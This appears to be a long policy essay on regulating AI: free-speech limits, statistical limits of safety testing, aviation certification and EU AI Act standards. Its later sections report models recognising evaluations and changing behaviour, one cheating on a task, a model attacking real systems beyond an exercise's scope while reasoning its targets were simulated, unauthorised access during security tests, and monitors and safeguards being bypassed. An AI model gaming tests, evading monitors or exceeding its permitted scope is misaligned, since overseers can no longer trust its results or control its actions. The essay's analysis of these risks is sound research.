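
### What a duty to prevent harm does to lawful speech

In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. A careful bookseller would have sold only the books he had inspected, and the public would have lost access to many lawful ones. FIRE expects much the same from AI rules, warning that they encourage developers "to suppress lawful outputs" to avoid legal trouble.

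Suppose people ask a chatbot 100,000 questions about poisons in a month, ten of which come from people planning to hurt someone. A filter that stops nine of those ten might also refuse 5,000 questions from nurses, novelists and worried parents. If the law fines the developer for each dangerous answer but never for a needless refusal, the developer has a strong incentive to use the filter. Thousands of people would then lose lawful answers even though the government had not banned those answers. The size of this effect would depend on the filter and the fine, and it would be smaller under a rule that required reasonable care than under one that punished every failure.

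Colorado's law requires "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. xAI sued in April 2026, saying that the law would "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit two weeks later, objecting that the law exempts algorithms that discriminate to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The trial court put enforcement on hold at the parties' joint request, without deciding the constitutional questions. HR Dive reports that xAI was to renew its challenge within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law.

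Colorado has a good reply when an AI system makes decisions. Rejecting a loan application is an act, even if a computer generates the rejection letter. In 2006 the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but that this hardly makes the ban a regulation of speech. xAI's argument is stronger to the extent that the law makes a developer alter a general-purpose chatbot that also discusses race and sex with the public.

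Minnesota's law is harder to describe as a rule about decisions. Since 1 August 2026 it has barred companies from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photo did not show, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued in late July, and the Justice Department backed it (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

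The Eighth Circuit suspended the law on 2 October during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it gives little indication of how the judges will finally rule. Even a victory for xAI might be narrow. Minnesota could lose because its law covers some lawful images and still be free to write a tighter one. Volokh thinks the First Amendment probably protects AI output in general, but he notes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) that the usual exceptions, such as defamation, still apply.

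People who favour product duties answer that a faulty tool does not become immune because it works with words. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a product-liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The judges treated the book as a collection of ideas and distinguished it from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. They also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product. A triage model resembles the charts, while a chatbot asked about mushrooms resembles both the charts and the book. No higher court has said which comparison courts should follow.

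Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, told the NetCaucus panel that some of a developer's design choices are expressive but many are not. A federal court in San Jose made a similar distinction for social media in August 2026. It treated a platform's blocking of speech as protected but not its recommendations, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which criticizes the ruling as badly wrong. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

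### Making developers disclose

Audits and safety reports depend on companies disclosing information, and the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. It held, by five votes to four, that the law was probably unconstitutional. The Court declined to apply its most lenient test, from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements, because that test covers only factual and uncontroversial information about a business's own services. The notices described the state's services, and abortion is a controversial subject.

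The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this compelled companies to give opinions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and ruled for X, and California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

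xAI is now using these precedents against another California law, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information and when the developer collected it. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes xAI's argument that the law compels it to speak and could give its secrets to rivals. California replies that facts that help customers compare products are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes its brief.

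In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused, for the time being, to block California's law. He also found that xAI had not identified its supposed trade secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later, and the law remains in force. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

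Some free-speech advocates support California here. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* announced a brief arguing that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products. Coleman takes a stricter view and counts compulsory labels and warnings on AI content among the rules most at risk.

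Legislators can draw on the distinction between facts and opinions when they write disclosure rules. How much computation a developer used and how often a model failed a given test are facts, while whether the model is "fair" is partly an opinion. The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires contain both, since they describe a company's procedures and how much risk the company thinks acceptable. No appeals court has ruled on a law of that kind. In November the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their direct emissions but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges treat AI in the same way, measured results will be easier to obtain than forecasts of what a model might do.

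### Pressure without a law

Officials can sometimes influence what chatbots say without passing a law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to several AI companies demanding an explanation after chatbots reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A company that receives such a letter may find it cheaper to change the answers than to defend them. FIRE worries that developers will have to reshape their models "to fit every new political climate".

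The Supreme Court set a limit on such pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the government dislikes. Officials may still criticise a company or try to persuade it.

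But getting a court to decide such a case can be hard. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that the government would probably cause them a specific injury that a court order could prevent. The court noted that platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had been doing so before officials asked.

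Chatbot users would probably have even more trouble, because nobody can see the answer a model would have given before its developer retrained it, whereas a removed post leaves a trace. The developer could sue, but may prefer to keep the government's goodwill. This problem is also an argument for regulation, because a published law would have given OpenAI something to challenge when officials asked it to limit the GPT-5.6 launch. Some requests don't concern speech. Asking a developer to delay a model because it is good at breaking into computers is different from asking the developer to make it rank a president higher, but the public may be unable to find out which request officials made.

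### Licences before release

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone can hear it. The *Bernstein* panel objected to the encryption rules partly on this ground, because officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or prompt review by a judge. If a model is a tool for speaking, requiring a licence to release it is rather like requiring one to run a printing press.

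The comparison is weaker when the licence depends on what a model can do. Nobody calls drug approval censorship, even though it also covers the words on the label. A model that can attack a power station's computers raises a danger that has little to do with anyone's opinions. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent is a harder case because the danger lies in the information. (How to tell a safety rule from control of content is a question in its own right.)

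Even a licence for speech is sometimes lawful. When the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship procedure in 1965, it said that a lawful scheme would need quick decisions and prompt court review, and that the censor would have to prove a film was unprotected. Licensing bills with deadlines, written reasons and appeals come closer to those requirements than unpublished federal practice does.

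Courts have occasionally allowed stricter limits on dangerous technical information. In 1979 a federal judge stopped The Progressive, a political magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, though the writer's sources were reportedly all public. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was valid. It is just as unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to require a licence to release an AI model. The answer may depend on whether a judge thinks the model is more like a publication or a weapon.

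## Whether tests can show that an AI system is safe enough

A government that withholds a licence because a model is dangerous will usually have to point to test results, and so will a developer who says the model is safe. The fictional triage model missed 14 of 1,000 urgent patients, or 1.4%, against a limit of 2%. Suppose the auditor had found nothing wrong with the records, and they were a random sample from all the hospitals that would use the model.

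The 1.4% would still describe only those 1,000 patients. Another thousand would have produced a slightly different count, and the rate among all future patients may be higher or lower. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. For 14 misses in 1,000, the range is about 0.8% to 2.3%, so the model's true miss rate may be above the 2% limit even though it passed the test. A model with a true miss rate of exactly 2% would have 14 or fewer misses in about one test in ten.

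The committee could demand that the whole interval lie below 2%, which would allow at most 11 misses in 1,000 cases. That rule would protect patients better, but a model with a true miss rate of 1.4% would pass only about a quarter of the time. A larger sample helps both patients and the company. With 70 misses in 5,000 cases, which is also 1.4%, the interval narrows to about 1.1% to 1.8%. A standard that sets a numerical limit therefore also needs to specify how many cases the tester must run and how much uncertainty the regulator will accept.

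### What a clean record proves

When failures are much rarer than missed triage cases, a tester may run thousands of trials without seeing any failures, and must then estimate how high the failure rate could still be.

If p is the chance of failure in one trial, the chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after n passes is the one that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

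By the same rule, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. If an expert took five minutes to judge each answer, the judging would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. Even then the result might not reassure anyone, because at a rate of one failure in a million, a model that answers a billion requests a day fails a thousand times a day.

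*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffer 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles they drive. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) therefore concludes that it may not be possible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road.

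That figure assumes no deaths, but real cars will sometimes kill people. Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than putting a ceiling on it. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so an estimate within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock point out that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are. They are more hopeful about injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths. A few million miles without an injury or a crash could show that the cars match human drivers on those measures.

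These calculations rest on assumptions that often don't hold for AI products. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), posted on a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini as noting that the RAND argument assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. Strictly, the count must restart after each software update. The trials also have to be independent, and a thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions.

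Even a precisely measured average failure rate is a poor guide to the danger from attackers, because they do not choose their inputs at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an ordinary user will probably never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

### How regulators approve aircraft software

Aviation regulators faced this problem long before AI developers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a program would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure would give them only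 a crude estimate of the failure rate.

Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as the experimenters removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the program would reach the required reliability once the experimenters had removed 23 bugs. Finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years, because testers notice a bug only when it causes a failure, which that one would very rarely do.

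Redundancy gives less protection than a simple calculation suggests, because separately written programs don't fail independently. An aircraft can run three versions of a program, each written by a different team, and follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have, evidently because different people make mistakes in the same places.

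This result matters for AI because developers want one model to catch another's mistakes. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a frontier model now typically reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1% of all dangerous actions. A dangerous action would then get past the monitor in one task in 100,000, but only if the monitor is no worse than usual on the tasks where the agent goes wrong. Two models trained on similar data may well share blind spots. Testing for shared blind spots runs into the same difficulty as before, because the cases that matter, where both models fail at once, are rare.

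Butler and Finelli did find an exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can try out in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the standard. Some uses of AI are closer to this than to an autopilot, since testers can run many copies of a model at once and faster than people would use it. But a person or another program has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

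Regulators approve aircraft software without measuring its failure rate. American and European regulators accept an industry standard, DO-178C, which gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from facts about a program's development, on the grounds that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). By contrast, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, but states that testers can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability with it.

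DO-178C calls for evidence about how engineers built and checked the program. They first grade the software by the worst that could happen if it failed. For the highest grade, they must write down everything the program has to do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and have someone other than the programmer verify much of the work. The tests must also show that each condition in the program's logic affects its decisions. For example, if the software may reverse the engines' thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is at idle, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes the decision.

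NASA engineers Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that a life-critical system should have few enough interacting parts, behaving simply enough, that engineers can model its failures. None of this gives engineers a measured failure rate of one in a billion. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". Confidence in flight software comes from a disciplined process and decades of flying rather than from a calculated failure rate.

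A regulator could apply parts of this method to AI, such as grading systems by their worst consequences and requiring independent checking. But developers can't trace requirements to code in a trained model, because nobody wrote code to meet them, and a test that uses all of the model's numbers would reveal little about its logic. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing a system from the outside, which is not considered sufficient on its own in aviation. This is probably a more serious obstacle than the number of miles or trials needed, because developers can pay for more trials.

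### Whether a test measures what matters

A large sample of tasks does not help if they are the wrong tasks. AI researchers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many were presented as measuring something that has no agreed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only about one in six used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance.

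A benchmark score looks exact, which makes it easy to miss that it may not predict how a model performs in real use. Suppose a developer reports that a model gets 92% on a medical exam. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and leaves out the rest, while a real patient may mention a sore arm and forget to mention a tight chest. The score might still predict how well the model advises patients, but someone would have to observe it doing so to find out.

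*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a test of that more direct kind. Language models had done well on written biology questions, raising fears that they could teach beginners dangerous laboratory skills. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

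This trial is much better evidence about real-world danger than a quiz score, and its result is somewhat reassuring. But hardly anyone in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones before the results came out in February 2026. A regulator who wanted evidence of this quality for each new model would need a much faster method or would have to hold models back for months.

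In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how AI agents on long tasks responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in actual use. All six models they studied showed good behavior less often in the tests than in comparable situations in actual use. Overly pessimistic tests err on the side of caution, but they can still mislead a regulator who is choosing between models, because the size of the gap varied. It was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

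### Models that recognise a test

Those wrong guesses are a symptom of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This awareness could let a model pass safety tests by behaving differently during them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests.

AI models now very often recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI found that, in almost every case of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that finding, says that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

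A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic tried to measure this for its Mythos 5.2 system card, the document that reports its tests of the model. Investigators examined the model's internal states during simulated audits, and a second model judged whether awareness of the test had shaped a particular choice. It judged that awareness had done so in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the card does not estimate the size or even the direction of the effect, so readers cannot tell whether the model would have behaved worse if it had been unaware of the test.

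Two experiments in November 2026 tried to find out by changing what the model knew. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen found that merely telling an agent about the evaluation did not significantly change its behaviour, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure changed it a lot. A false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

A smaller experiment by an outsider fits OpenAI's result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, which it did in 34% of runs. The rate dropped to 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, which revealed roughly what the test was about. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took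 only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

If this is right, a regulator should worry less about whether a model suspects it is being tested and more about whether it can guess the test's purpose. No fixed correction to the scores will work, because the OpenAI models looked worse in tests than in use, while Fable 5.2 looked better once it had the hint. It would be more useful to require developers to run the same situations with and without hints about the purpose and publish the difference. If a model behaves the same way in both conditions, its results are fairly trustworthy, even if it often remarks that it might be in a test.

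Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 the British institute ran a security exercise in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases were off.

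The institute's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree.

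Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed that nothing was real. This seems right, since a model that can convince itself that people are simulated may also do so outside a test. When a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour deserves more doubt than its bad behaviour.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

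Tests provide the strongest evidence when they find a dangerous ability or a flaw in a safeguard. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer even once, it is able to do so, regardless of objections about the test's sample size or validity. Similarly, a tester who finds a working way around a safeguard has proved that the safeguard is flawed.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, said that every system the institute had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. It also reported progress, as the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

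The same figures show why finding no hole proves less than finding one. If the experts had stopped after an hour, they would have found a hole in the older model but none in the newer one, and might have declared the newer one secure. Whether testers find a hole depends on their skill, time and tools as well as on the model. UK AISI treats its counts of models cheating in evaluations as lower bounds for a similar reason, because the monitor used to detect cheating may miss some of it.

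No test can therefore show that a model has no dangerous ability, even without Rice's theorem. Testers can still gather fairly good evidence when a model's abilities fall far short of dangerous ones. If specialists spend weeks helping a model and it still fails at tasks far easier than making a weapon, a regulator can reasonably conclude that it will not help a novice make one this year. That conclusion holds only if the specialists really tried and nobody has since retrained the model or given it better tools. As models improve, the gap shrinks, and developers have to argue from the strength of their safeguards instead, which is harder to test.

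Developers combine fixed tests with other methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to make a model misbehave, and discusses where each falls short. OpenAI has also agreed to let Transluce, an outside non-profit, spend six weeks examining how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, according to the non-profit's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

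### Learning from incidents and staged release

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The British exercise was meant to measure hacking skill, but it also exposed a willingness to attack strangers. After reporting the incident in August 2026, the institute paused its most dangerous cyber tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The report led to these changes within about two months, while most standards committees take longer to act.

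Finding incidents also takes effort. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the connection wrongly. Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

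Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the occasions on which the failure could have happened, and incident reports seldom include one. Four divided by 481 million is not a failure rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, and a model did part of the searching. Reporting is also incomplete, even for events that are hard to hide. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that American figures miss 25% of injuries from road crashes and 60% of the crashes.

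Staged release can provide some of the trials that testing before release lacks. A developer gives a model to a small group, monitors its use, and widens access if no serious problems appear. If 10,000 people each use it for 100 tasks and there are no serious failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. This assumes that someone would have noticed a failure and that later users behave like the early ones. Because the tasks are real, the developer also does not have to guess whether a benchmark resembles real use.

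The early users are rarely typical, however. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 went to selected partners, and a developer choosing partners will avoid people who might want to build a weapon. A preview without reported problems is therefore good evidence about ordinary mistakes, but not about misuse. A preview of a few weeks will also miss harms that take years to appear, such as a gradual loss of skill among nurses who rely on a triage model.

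RAND noted that putting driverless cars on the road early might improve them faster and so save more lives overall, but that a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. A regulator can limit the damage from early use by deciding in advance which events will stop the rollout, and by exposing no more people at each stage than it could accept being hurt by an undiscovered fault. For the triage model, the first stage might be one hospital, where a nurse checks every patient the model ranks as able to wait. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, no first stage is small enough, because the harm from a single failure could spread far beyond the people who agreed to try it.

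## Whether standards can be written in time, and who decides what they say

Before a test can decide whether a product may be sold, someone has to write down what counts as a pass. In the European Union, private standards bodies mainly do this. Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but by then these bodies had finished only one of the standards that explain how to comply. Legislators postponed the rules. Finishing the other standards will require political choices as well as technical work.

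### From a request to a legal effect

Since 1985, European product laws have set out "essential requirements", such as the AI Act's demand for an appropriate level of accuracy, and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission starts by sending a formal request to one or more of three recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies, which had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The scope of the request includes data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management.

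National bodies nominate experts, who write the drafts in working groups and try to reach consensus. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They explain the law and point out where a draft departs from it, but they have no vote.

A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, where outsiders can comment through their national body. The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. An approved standard has no special legal force until the Commission assesses it. The Commission's checklist includes whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether different testers would get the same result. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

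When a company follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). If a cited standard contained the 2% limit from the triage example, a company that met the limit would not have to argue about whether 2% was "appropriate". Standards are voluntary, so another company could use a different method, but it would typically have to prove that its method protected people at least as well (Pouget, 2023, *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*). Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

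### Planned and actual dates

The Commission made its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026. The Commission issued a revised request in June 2025, with a new deadline of August 2025 according to the Parliament's timeline and August 2026 according to one from the Council of the European Union. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for every requested standard except one.

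In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on a temporary shortcut. If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can publish the standard without a formal vote, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then can't address comments from the enquiry until the next version. Companies get the standard sooner, but a fault that a consumer group finds in the draft may remain in the published version.

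The one finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC sent it to enquiry on 30 October 2025, when a catalogue record, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, listed its publication date as 31 January 2027. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, about half a year before that date. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A later catalogue record, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows a formal vote closing in June, so CEN and CENELEC apparently did not need the shortcut for this standard.

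| Step | Planned date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of all the requested standards | April 2025, then August 2025 or August 2026 (official sources differ) | One delivered; the rest were still in development in October |
| Adoption of EN 18286 | Publication by 31 January 2027, in the draft's catalogue record | Adopted 12 July 2026 |
| Citation of EN 18286 | Later in 2026, as expected after its approval | In effect since 14 October 2026 |
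| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as triage and hiring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

JTC 21 has produced more than this table shows. It has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to a Luxembourg government information sheet from Portail Qualité. The published ones include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. But only EN 18286 gives a company the presumption of conformity.

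EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise responsibilities, keep documents and control a system from design to retirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) is generous in saying that "this standard changes everything," because the triage company could follow every clause and still not know how many urgent patients its model is allowed to miss. A standard on accuracy would have to set that limit.

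### What the digital omnibus changed

The European Union postponed the rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or "Digital Omnibus on AI". It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses. According to its preamble, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards. Legislators instead chose fixed dates that will apply whether or not the standards are ready, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. This was probably the better choice, because companies that help write the standards could otherwise have delayed their own obligations by working slowly.

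Because the dates are fixed, companies will have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means if JTC 21 is late again, and national authorities may disagree with them and with one another. The Commission can write "common specifications" when standards bodies fail. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

The omnibus also changed some of the rules themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and it simplifies paperwork for smaller companies. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that under the omnibus the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can instead add AI requirements under the existing machinery law.

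The omnibus creates more work for the standards bodies by directing the Commission to request standards that would help a company comply with the AI Act and another product law together. Those standards are supposed to build on the AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus did not fix this. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time. Whether or not the Act asks too much, the extra time does not clarify its accuracy requirement, and JTC 21 still has to do so.

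### Why the work is slow

Pouget predicted much of this trouble in January 2023, before the drafting began. A harmonised standard has to give companies an objectively verifiable way to comply with the law. But Pouget argued that nobody knew how to make neural networks, the kind of model behind most recent advances in AI, reliably meet requirements on safety and fundamental rights, or how to test whether they did.

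Pouget expected that the standards would either be too weak because they relied on imperfect tests, be vague or unfinished, or be so strict that they kept many neural networks out of high-risk uses. So far they are mostly unfinished, and the EU has delayed its rules instead of keeping the systems off the market.

The Commission's review partly supports Pouget's explanation. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The explanation also fits the fact that a management standard came first, since a committee can describe good record-keeping without knowing how to measure a model's safety. But ignorance is probably not the whole explanation. The experts worked for their first year from a bill that legislators were still changing, and a committee that seeks consensus can be slow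 even on an easy subject.

Some delay can be useful because, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, people who write rules later know more about the harm they are trying to prevent. The standards bodies benefit only if they use the time to learn from systems in use, but the Act will produce much less evidence about those systems while its main duties are postponed.

### A code of practice in nine months

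The EU took a faster route for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Drafting of a code of practice began on 30 September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. That was about ten weeks after the legal deadline, but three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code. About 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil-society groups, could comment on successive drafts.

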